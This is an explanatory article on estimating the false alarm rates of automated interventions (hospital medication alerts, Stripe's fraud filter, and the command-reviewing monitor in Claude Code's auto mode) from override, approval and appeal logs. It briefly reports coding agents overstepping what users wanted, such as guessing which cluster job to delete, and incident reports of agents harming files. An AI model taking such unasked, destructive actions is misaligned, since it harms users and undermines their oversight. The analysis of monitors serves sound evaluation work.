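# Measuring the false alarm rate of automated interventions without reference labels

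## What a false alarm rate is, and why the labels are missing

The false alarm rate of an automated system, also called the false positive rate, is the share of harmless actions on which the system intervenes. It matters wherever software can interrupt what people or other software are trying to do, such as prescribing a drug, paying by card or running a command. To calculate it, an evaluator must know which actions were harmless, and most organisations that run such systems have no record of that for the actions the systems stopped. They lack reference labels, which are judgements of each intervention that come from neither the system nor the person who had to respond to it.

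An intervention is a warning, a hold or a block. A hold pauses an action until someone or something clears it, and a block prevents the action. The monitor is the automated system that decides whether to intervene. The details vary between monitors, as three examples will show.

In the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, software checks each medication order against rules on dose, age, allergy, kidney function and drug interactions, and shows a text warning when an order breaks one. The doctor can ignore the warning and confirm the order. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports 39,286 of these alerts on 374,133 orders over eleven months.

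The payments company Stripe runs a fraud filter, Radar, that scores each online payment and then lets it through, blocks it or sends it to a further security check. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, Radar blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a second AI model reviews the riskier commands before they run. When that model denies a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

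### Four outcomes and two different rates

Every action a monitor checks is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either stops it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. For now, "harmful" means that the action met the evaluator's criterion for stopping it. Suppose 200 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor stops 80% of the harmful ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones.

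| | Monitor intervenes | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 160 (warranted) | 40 (misses) | 200 |
| Harmless action | 399 (false alarms) | 99,401 | 99,800 |
| Total | 559 | 99,441 | 100,000 |

The false alarm rate is the 399 false alarms divided by the 99,800 harmless actions, or 0.4%. This is the chance that any one harmless action is interrupted, which matters to users whose work is harmless. The false alarm share is the same 399 divided by the 559 interventions, or about 71%. People who have to read the alarms will care more about this figure, because it is the chance that the next alarm is false.

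The two come apart because harmless actions so heavily outnumber harmful ones. If *p* is the fraction of actions that are harmful, *d* the fraction of harmful actions that the monitor stops, and *f* the false alarm rate, then

false alarm share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

If harmful actions were ten times rarer than in the table and the monitor stayed the same, 20 actions in 100,000 would be harmful, and the monitor would stop 16 of them along with 400 harmless ones. The false alarm share would rise to 96%. If harmful actions were ten times more common than in the table, it would drop to about 20%. So a false alarm share measured in one workplace is a poor guide to the share in another where harm is more or less frequent. The false alarm rate is a better guide, though an imperfect one, because the harmless actions in the second workplace may look more suspicious than those in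 the first.

An early analysis of this problem in computer security is *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999). Its example is a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which touches about ten records, so about 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a detector far more than the detection rate does. The inputs were assumptions, as Axelsson acknowledged, but the same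 arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for something rare.

Even with a low false alarm rate, a large share of Radar's blocks can be mistakes. Stripe puts fraud at roughly 1 payment in 1,000, so a million payments would include about 1,000 fraudulent ones. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, Radar would also block 999 legitimate payments. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be false alarms, and the share would be higher if it missed any. A later Stripe guide, *Payment fraud detection*, gives a hypothetical example with the same amount of fraud and a 1% false alarm rate, in which there are about ten false alarms for every correct block.

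Nobody can do this calculation for auto mode from the published numbers, because the article doesn't estimate *p*, how often an agent attempts something harmful. The 0.4% in the table is the rate Anthropic measured on 10,000 real operations by its employees' agents.

Published work often confuses the two quantities, and their names are unreliable, so a reader should first check the denominator of any such percentage. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, surveyed 22 systematic reviews of medical alerts and tallied "inappropriate alert rate" and "false alarm rate" as a single measure, although by their own definitions the first divides by all alerts and the second by all events that called for no alert. HealthExec's *JAMIA* reports a "false positive alert rate" of 20% from a study by Allison McCoy and colleagues of alerts for patients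 with kidney injury. Reviewers judged 391 of 487 alerts appropriate, and the 20% is the remaining 96 divided by 487, which makes it a false alarm share. Calculating the false alarm rate would also require a count of the harmless orders that raised no alert.

### Why the labels are missing

The operator of the monitor in the table can read the two column totals, 559 and 99,441, from the logs, and will learn of some of the 40 misses when something breaks or a customer complains. The operator cannot see how the 559 divides into 160 correct blocks and 399 false alarms, because a block that works prevents the event that would have shown whether it was needed. For example, cardholders usually dispute a fraudulent payment that goes through, but they can never dispute one that Radar blocks. An honest customer who gives up at the checkout may also leave much the same trace as a thief who gives up.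 Stripe concedes that merchants find the false alarm rate hard to measure precisely, since they do not always know why a customer abandoned a purchase. Its engineering article gives the 0.1% figure without explaining how the company established which blocked payments were legitimate. Outcomes therefore exist only for the actions that the monitor allowed, which differ systematically from the ones it stopped.

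The logs set an upper limit on the false alarm rate. If all 559 interventions were false alarms, the rate would be only about 0.56%. By the same reasoning, the false alarm rate at the Seoul hospital, where alerts amounted to 10.5% of orders, was at most about 10.5%, provided that few bad orders went through without an alert. The logs don't limit the false alarm share, which could be anything from zero to 100%.

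A warning that a person can dismiss differs slightly from a block, because the action may still go ahead. But if a doctor heeds an alert about a prescription, nobody sees what the prescription would have done, just as with a block. If the doctor prescribes anyway and the patient stays well, the alert may still have been correct, since most risky prescriptions injure nobody.

Harm is also rare and often discovered late. A random sample of 1,000 actions from the example would contain, on average, two harmful ones and five or six interventions, too few for a useful estimate. Stripe notes that merchants often learn of a dispute only weeks after the payment. To test how much auto mode misses, Anthropic could assemble only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, because for each one, the agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to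 capture and label it.

Anthropic drew those 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include a dangerous command that an employee approved without reading and nobody noticed later. The person who responds to an intervention is the easiest source of labels, and logs of overrides (decisions to go ahead despite an intervention) contain many of them. However, that person is busy, wants the task finished, and may have stopped reading the warnings, so their response is some evidence but not an independent judgement.

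### Warranted, harmful, well handled

An evaluator who obtains labels still has to decide what they should record. People who call an intervention "right" may mean that it was warranted by what was known at the time, that harm would have followed without it, or that the person who received it responded well. The same intervention can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another.

One incident that Anthropic describes shows how the first two can differ. A user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job whose name looked closest, and tried to delete it. It may have picked the right job, in which case deletion would have harmed nobody. A block was still warranted, because the agent was guessing and the job could have belonged to someone else. Conversely, a prescription that nobody had reason to question can cause an unpredictable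 reaction, and a monitor that let it pass made no error given the information it had.

The response to a warning has to be judged separately, because a doctor may rightly override a valid one, for instance when the patient has taken the two drugs together for years or when every alternative is worse. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the alerts had already gone through a screen meant to remove unimportant ones. The study took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, 496 in all, and still classed 68% of them as appropriate. For the rest, it reported the dangers the drug combinations exposed patients to, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. These are judgements about risk at the time of prescribing, not a count of injuries.

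Park and colleagues graded alerts and responses separately for 382 alerts, which makes the independence of the two visible:

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert appropriate (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert inappropriate (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors responded well to 92% of the alerts, while only 7% of the alerts deserved to appear. Someone who took good responses as a sign of good alerts would have had it almost exactly backwards. (The sample came from 20 alerts that doctors overrode especially often, so the 7% does not describe the hospital's alerts as a whole.)

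It is usually best to count an intervention as a false alarm if it was unwarranted given the information the monitor had. The monitor can act only on that information, and a blocked action has no outcome to check. However, deciding what was warranted takes judgement, and judges disagree, whereas whether a card was stolen is a matter of fact. The payments industry mostly goes by the facts, and Stripe counts any legitimate payment that a system declines as a false positive, however suspicious it looked. This convention is defensible, but it means that the false alarm rates of a payment company and a hospital measure somewhat different things.

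### Fixing the criterion and the unit

The criterion for a warranted intervention has to be written down before counting starts. Reasonable criteria can give very different results, so an evaluator who chooses one after seeing them can report almost any false alarm rate. The Seoul alerts, for example, came from fixed rules that ignored the individual patient's condition. Hardly any of the alerts would be false if the criterion were whether the order matched the rule. The reviewers instead judged whether each alert suited the patient and helped the doctor prescribe, and by that criterion 93% of the sample were false.

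For AI agents, the hardest choice is how to treat the user's permission. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded real sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7 for severity whether or not the user ordered it. If the user did order it, blocking it is a false alarm if the criterion is user intent, but may be warranted if the criterion is severity. Auto mode also has "hard denies", which are actions the monitor is meant never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wanted to send them will consider the block a mistake, but a company security officer will disagree.

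The meaning of a false alarm rate also depends on the unit counted. Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 produces ten false alarms a day if the unit is a log record, and one a day if the unit is an event made up of ten records. Anthropic treats a chain of linked commands as one action, which lowers the number of actions and can move the rate in either direction. Similarly, if the monitor denies an agent's harmless upload and then two reworded versions of it, the log holds three false alarms, but they obstructed only one of the user's tasks.

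The false alarm rate changes most when it is counted per session instead of per action. If 0.4% of harmless commands trigger a false alarm, and errors are independent, a session of 25 harmless commands has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 100 has a 33% chance. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial, and offers this as evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't establish this, because at this rate false alarms alone would produce it in sessions of 25 harmless reviewed commands.

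Stripe's ten-to-one example starts from percentages of transactions but ends with a ratio of legitimate to fraudulent customers, a change of units that even careful writers can make without noticing. Counted in people, the ratio could be much worse than ten to one, because one thief may try forty stolen cards in an evening, while an honest customer whose card the system declines often does not try again.

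## What override, approval and appeal logs record

Operators usually have records of how people responded to interventions, even when they cannot tell which interventions were warranted. The software logs each override and refusal, and often a reason, a response time or an appeal. These records are plentiful and easy to collect, but they depend on the users and the screen design as well as the monitor, so rates calculated from them can change substantially while the monitor's accuracy stays the same.

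### Override and approval rates

The override rate is the number of interventions that people overrode, divided by the number that they saw and could have overridden. The denominator therefore excludes alerts that never reached a screen and blocks that users could not bypass. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) calculated the rate for pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They divided the number of alerts that users did not accept or acknowledge by the number that appeared.

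For a coding agent, the equivalent of the override rate is the approval rate, the share of permission prompts that the user approves. A permission prompt holds a command until the user answers, so approving the prompt counts as an override even if it contains no warning.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Counting rules alone can produce a wide spread, because many responses are neither a clear override nor a clear acceptance. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* followed an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which fired 1,243 times. Users overrode it 742 times and deferred it 182 times by choosing "remind me next visit". In 283 of the overrides, the user's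 stated reason was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, which is arguably a way of taking the alert seriously. The override rate could be any of these:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 742 / 1,243 | 59.6% |
| Deferrals left out of the denominator | 742 / 1,061 | 69.9% |
| Deferrals counted as overrides | 924 / 1,243 | 74.3% |
| Promises to repeat the measurement not counted as overrides | 459 / 1,243 | 36.9% |

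With deferred alerts, a second problem is that the completion rate depends on whether it is calculated per firing or per visit. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that reminders about helping patients to stop smoking fired again after staff postponed them. If a doctor postpones a reminder twice and then completes it, the completion rate is one in three per firing but 100% per visit. The unit also affects the measured frequency of alerts. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, alerts occurred on 4.3% of infusion starts but only 2.5% of distinct infusions.

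Users of those pumps overrode 73.6% of the alerts, reprogrammed the pump after 3.1% and cancelled after the other 23.3%. An evaluator cannot tell from the log alone whether someone who cancelled gave up on the dose or entered it again. At the Seoul hospital, Park and colleagues found that many alerts logged as accepted were really overrides, because doctors re-entered the same order within 48 hours. Refusals can mislead in the same way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who prefers to delete files by hand, even when the agent proposes deleting them for a good reason. The log would then record a refusal even though the files were deleted.

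When an alert appears also affects the override rate. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* observed staff at an English hospital and found that they were significantly less likely to override alerts about preventing blood clots when the alerts appeared outside ward rounds. The sample was only 119 alerts, but the finding suggests that a hospital could lower its override rate by changing when staff prescribe.

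### Stated reasons and response times

Some systems prompt users for a reason with each override. The usual statistic is the share of overrides that cite a given reason. This is higher than the reason's share of all alerts, because people who heed an alert give no reason. In the blood pressure study, the promise to repeat the measurement accounts for 38% of overrides but 23% of all alerts.

Many stated reasons are uninformative. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors had to pick a reason from a menu. For 81% of the overrides they picked one of two uninformative entries, either "no overridden reason selected" (37.7%) or "physician approved override" (43.3%), which only restates what happened. Doctors typed a reason in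 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". These percentages depend partly on the menu's wording, so a hospital that removed the two uninformative options would collect more specific reasons, though not necessarily truer ones.

Response time is the interval between when an intervention appears and when the user answers it. It can be calculated only for interventions that someone answered. The median is safer than the mean because a few users leave an alert open while they do something else. A hospital that makes doctors type a reason before they can dismiss an alert will record longer times even if nobody reads the alerts more carefully.

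Response times are also hard to interpret. A short time may mean that the person already knew the alert. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, and many felt they could recognise a familiar alert at a glance and deal with it correctly. A long time may mean careful thought or a confusing message.

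### Appeals and complaints

A block that nobody can dismiss produces no overrides, so the nearest equivalent is an appeal. The appeal rate is the number of appeals divided by the number of blocks that the affected people knew about and could contest. The reversal rate is the number of blocks that the operator reversed on appeal divided by the number of appeals it has decided.

Suppose that all 559 interventions in the earlier example, of which 399 were false alarms, were blocks. If 20 wrongly blocked people and 5 rightly blocked people appeal, and the operator decides every case correctly, the appeal rate is 4.5% and the reversal rate is 80%, while the actual share of false alarms is 71%. If the operator then adds an appeal button to the block message and three times as many people in each group appeal, the appeal rate rises to 13.4% although the monitor has not changed. The original 20 reversals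 show that at least 20 of the 559 interventions were false alarms, but the people who appeal are not a random sample, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the rest.

Complaints correspond even less closely to individual blocks, because one message may concern a dozen blocks or none in particular. They also arrive late, so an evaluator should assign each complaint to the month of the block, not the month the customer wrote.

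With AI agents, the user may never notice a denial, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. According to Anthropic, auto mode refers the decision to the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Counts of these referrals resemble appeal data, but they depend on the thresholds. If Anthropic lowered the limit on consecutive denials from three to two, referrals would rise even if the monitor's decisions stayed the same.

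### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to interventions because they receive many of them. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms, overload and desensitisation. In overload, people receive more information than they have time to sort, so they stop separating useful alerts from useless ones. In desensitisation, people gradually respond less to an alert as they see it repeatedly. A hospital should cut the number of uninformative alerts if overload is the main cause, and retire old alerts or change how they look if desensitisation is.

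In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians at community health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 drug alerts about interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

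The researchers compared each clinician's acceptance rate with the number of patients and visits, the patients' other illnesses, alerts per visit, and the share of alerts that were repeats. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received for the same patient in the same year. Repeats made up about 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of drug alerts. They used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand.

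Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These reductions are relative, so a clinician who would accept 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. The number of patients and visits made no difference.

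This fits the overload explanation, but the study compared clinicians with one another rather than changing how many reminders each received. Clinicians whose patients trigger many reminders may also see more that do not apply. Dismissing a reminder may itself cause repeats, because the reminder can reappear at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often, which contradicts a simple overload account. Ancker and colleagues suspected that this was due to a factor they had not measured, such as patients who take many drugs.

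As evidence of overload, they also cite an earlier study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Fatigue may have eased, but the removal could account for the whole drop even if pharmacists treated the remaining alerts exactly as before. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

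If clinicians were becoming desensitised, their acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline. Only six new reminders in the New York data ran long enough to check, and only one, for flu vaccination, showed this pattern. Its acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. The test is weak because it covers only six reminders, and because the clinicians were each receiving over 4,000 reminders a year and may have been desensitised before any of the new ones arrived. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research did decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

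In the New York data, acceptance also depended on who received the alert. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, though both groups rarely did (0.9% and 0.2% of alerts, respectively). If a clinic moved all its prescribing from physicians to nurse practitioners, it could report that acceptance had quadrupled, or that the override rate fell from 99.8% to 99.1%, even though the alerts had not changed.

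Newton and colleagues interviewed junior doctors, who described several forms of alert fatigue. They no longer noticed some alerts, and dismissed others from the title or colour without reading them. Other alerts were tiring because they took so much effort to interpret. Some doctors said repetition had made them complacent, a form of desensitisation that did not appear in the New York logs. Yet doctors who dismissed familiar alerts instantly often did not feel fatigued. Newton and colleagues concluded that override rates and response times are not enough to measure fatigue, and recommended asking clinicians as well.

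Developers report something similar. The survey by Salerno and colleagues included questions about permission prompts. Of the 107 developers who answered them, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The last figure is probably too low, since people were reporting their own lapses. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

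### Users who switch the prompts off

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Refusals therefore fell by more than half, from about 7 in 100 prompts to 3 in 100. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing, and the approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

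Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' responses to the agent's plans of work, which they reject 39% of the time. This is good evidence that users do not approve everything, but weaker evidence that they neglect the prompts. A user may reject a plan simply to ask for a different approach, whereas a prompt usually concerns one step of a task already under way, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

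Neither percentage covers the commands that raised no prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. Depending on whether those are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules, 48% or about 24% of users let the agent run nearly anything without asking. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

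Users who switch off approval prompts no longer appear in the log, so the approval rate covers only the users and commands still subject to prompts. Suppose 50 users each approve 90 of 100 prompts and another 50 approve all 100, for an overall rate of 95%. If the second group switches off prompts, the rate falls to 90%, and users appear to have become more careful even though half of them have stopped reviewing anything. If the first group switches off prompts instead, because reading every one takes too long, the rate rises to 100%.

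Removing prompts for safe commands also distorts the approval rate. Anthropic cut prompts by 84% by running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. If users had been approving 93 of every 100 prompts, and would have approved all 84 that disappeared, they would now approve 9 of the remaining 16, or 56%, while still refusing the same 7 commands.

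Experienced users are also more likely to approve everything automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users do so in about 20% of sessions, and Anthropic puts the rate for experienced users at roughly twice that. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some of them evidently supervise by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action, which an evaluator would see only in a log of interruptions.

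Approval logs lack user decisions for some of the most important sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about coding agents. In 80 of them, the action was approved automatically, so an approval log would contain no user decision to examine. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, it showed a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user could not see.

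Approval rates from different periods may not be comparable either. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used auto mode by default. People on those plans who still answer every prompt have mostly chosen to, so they are unlikely to resemble the users whose decisions produced the 97% figure.

### What the logs are good for

Logs measure burden well, because an interruption takes up time whether or not it was warranted. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large hospital system where pop-up alerts appeared 53,106 times a month on inpatient wards and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds per alert. Dividing alert counts by the amount of work makes departments comparable. At the Riyadh hospitals, Alsaidan and colleagues counted 38 alerts for every 100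 outpatient medications and 323 for every 100 inpatient ones. Such numbers arise partly because a doctor who makes up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of several strengths can set off several duplicate-drug alerts at once.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns that an override is "not a direct synonym for fatigue" and advises managers to also track exposure, response times and the distribution of alerts across roles.

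Logs also help identify the alert types that most need examination. Of about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. The largest source was a reminder that nobody had verified which medicines a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and users took no action 99% of the time. An expert panel attributed this to timing, because the reminder appeared whenever a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Several of the other alerts existed to satisfy regulators, so the hospital could not simply remove them.

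Finally, a sudden change in the log is worth investigating. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for a Mayo Clinic alert that warns when a patient's isolation precautions do not match their infection. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it, but the hospital group had just ended universal masking against COVID-19. Most of the overrides came from one site, where many of the nurses were new and did not see checking isolation precautions as part of their job. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection control staff.

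They found this alert by plotting counts over time. The three alerts with sharp increases had an average override rate of 95.3%, compared with 95.0% for the eight stable alerts at the top of the list, so a dashboard with only override rates would probably not have shown the increases.

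## Why an override rate cannot show whether interventions were right

An override rate, whether high or low, cannot show how many alerts were right, because it depends on how people respond as well as on how many interventions were warranted. According to *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a study of intensive care, some experts have proposed that clinicians should accept at least 60% of alerts. That target is based on opinion, and no target of this kind can separate good alerts from bad ones.

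### One equation with three unknowns

Let *p* now be the share of interventions that were warranted (earlier, *p* stood for the share of actions that were harmful). Let *a* be the share of warranted interventions that people override, and *b* the share of false alarms that they override. The override rate, *r*, is then

*r* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The first term covers warranted interventions that people overrode, and the second covers false alarms that they overrode. The evaluator can get *r* from the log and wants to find 1 − *p*, the false alarm share. But *a* and *b* are also unknown, so there is one equation with three unknowns.

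Suppose two hospitals each log 1,000 alerts, and doctors at both override 90% of them. At Hospital A, only 10% of the alerts are good, and doctors override every bad alert and no good ones (*p* = 0.1, *a* = 0, *b* = 1). At Hospital B, 90% of the alerts are good, but doctors override 90% of good and bad alerts alike (*p* = 0.9, *a* = *b* = 0.9).

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted alerts | 100 | 900 |
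| Warranted alerts overridden | 0 | 810 |
| False alarms | 900 | 100 |
| False alarms overridden | 900 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm share | 90% | 10% |

Hospital A should remove or narrow its alerts. If Hospital B did the same, it would lose nine warranted alerts for every false one. Hospital B's problem is that doctors went ahead with 810 orders they should have reconsidered, and no one could tell this from the override rate.

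Many other possibilities lie between these two. If people override warranted interventions and false alarms equally often, the override rate is the same whatever the value of *p*, so a rate of 90% is compatible with any false alarm share from zero to 100%. Assuming that people override false alarms more often than warranted interventions hardly narrows this range, because *b* could exceed *a* by only a tiny amount.

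Collecting more of the same data does not help either. With a million alerts instead of a thousand, the evaluator would know *r* more precisely but would still have one equation. Splitting the log by month gives twelve equations but 36 unknowns, because each month has its own *p*, *a* and *b*. Even if *a* and *b* stayed constant all year, there would be 14 unknowns. Trends in the override rate are ambiguous for the same reason, including the fall among pharmacists after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts.

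The evaluator needs facts from outside the log. If the evaluator knew both *a* and *b*, and they differed, the equation could be solved for *p*. Planted dangers are one way to measure *a*. Reference labels for a random sample of all interventions would give *p* directly.

Labels for a random sample of only the overrides would give a range for the false alarm share. If the override rate is *r* and a share *q* of the overrides concerned false alarms, then at least *qr* of all interventions were false alarms. The upper limit is *qr* + (1 − *r*), because every intervention that people heeded might also have been false. With an override rate of 90% and *q* = 80%, the false alarm share is between 72% and 82%. This range is narrow because people heeded so few interventions. With an override rate of 20% and the same *q*, it would run from 16% to 96%.

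### Equal override rates, different alerts

Several of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed include this kind of label, because clinicians used patients' records to judge whether each override in a sample had been appropriate. The table gives results from four of these studies.

| Patients and type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
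| Outpatients, kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Outpatients, age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Outpatients, duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Inpatients, allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Inpatients, drug interaction | 68.2% | 62% |
| Inpatients, duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98% |
| Intensive care 2009–2011, kidney function | 74.4% | 27% |
| Intensive care 2016–2017, kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |

In the outpatient study, prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. If every appropriate override was of a false alarm and every other override was of a warranted alert, the calculation above gives a false alarm share of 71% to 94% for allergy alerts and 9% to 31% for kidney alerts. The assumption is only approximate, because a prescriber can rightly override a valid alert. Still, the two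 ranges are far apart, and a manager could not have seen that difference from the override rates alone.

A higher override rate doesn't reliably mean that a larger share of overrides were right. Among outpatients, prescribers overrode duplicate-drug alerts much less often than kidney alerts, but were right much more often when they did. Of the duplicate-drug and interaction alerts in the inpatient study, the type overridden less often also had the larger share of appropriate overrides. In intensive care, however, the study with the higher override rate found a larger share of overrides appropriate.

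The reviewers' judgements seem to correspond to real danger. In the later intensive-care study, there were 16.5 adverse drug events for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. These counts include potential events as well as definite ones, so the difference may partly reflect the reviewers' opinion of the risk.

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, looked in more detail at kidney alerts, which appeared when someone prescribed a drug that might be unsafe, or need a lower dose, for a patient with weak kidneys. At 36 primary care practices, prescribers received 4,120 alerts in three years and overrode 78.2%. Cho and colleagues reviewed 289 of the overrides and classed 29.4% as appropriate. The outpatient study in the table had an overlapping research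 team, covered the same three years and found nearly the same override rate, but its figure for appropriate overrides was 12%. Some of the difference may come from sampling, because Cho and colleagues sampled overrides only from prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts.

The 25 prescribers in this group who overrode most often dismissed 95.0% of their alerts, and the others dismissed 78.9%, but reviewers found similar shares of their overrides appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%). Differences between the prescribers could account for the whole gap in override rates. If 70% of the alerts were warranted for both sets of prescribers, and an override was inappropriate exactly when the alert was warranted, the frequent overriders dismissed about 97% of warranted alerts and 90% of false ones, while the others dismissed about 77% and 83%.

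These studies labelled only overridden alerts, so they contain no direct evidence about accepted ones. Park and colleagues reviewed both kinds at the Seoul emergency department. For each of 20 frequently overridden alerts, they drew ten cases logged as overridden and up to ten logged as accepted, for a total of 200 overrides and 182 acceptances. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then judged whether each alert had been relevant to the patient.

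Relevant alerts made up 7.3% of the sample (28 of 382), 7.0% of the logged overrides (14 of 200) and 7.7% of the logged acceptances (14 of 182). An evaluator who treated each override as a false alarm and each acceptance as a warranted alert would have mislabelled 182 of the 382 cases (48%), little better than labelling them at random.

With so few relevant alerts, the study could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about relevance (their kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and random disagreement tends to hide real differences. The sample excluded drug-interaction alerts and others that were hard to judge, so the result may not hold for those.

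The override rate also stays the same whichever criterion defines a false alarm, although that choice mattered a great deal for the Seoul alerts. Alsaidan and colleagues had pharmacists review 307 overrides at the two Riyadh hospitals, where doctors overrode 95.2% of alerts. About 80% of the reviewed alerts had followed the software's own rules, so only about a fifth were false alarms by that criterion. But the pharmacists also considered 79% of the overrides appropriate for the patient, so most of the same alerts may have been unwarranted by a criterion based on the patient's needs.

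### Override reasons as labels

The reasons people give for overriding could supply the missing labels. A doctor who selects "Inaccurate warning" from a menu is giving almost exactly the judgment the evaluator needs. The intensive-care study mentioned at the start of this section tested how reliable such reasons are.

At a large American teaching hospital, clinicians who overrode an alert could choose one of six reasons or give none. In five months, clinicians in six intensive care units overrode 26,501 alerts and chose "Inaccurate warning" for 268 of them, or 1.0%. Of those 268, 93 concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions, and two reviewers checked each of these against the patient's record, using criteria fixed in advance.

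| Type of alert | "Inaccurate warning" overrides checked | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) |

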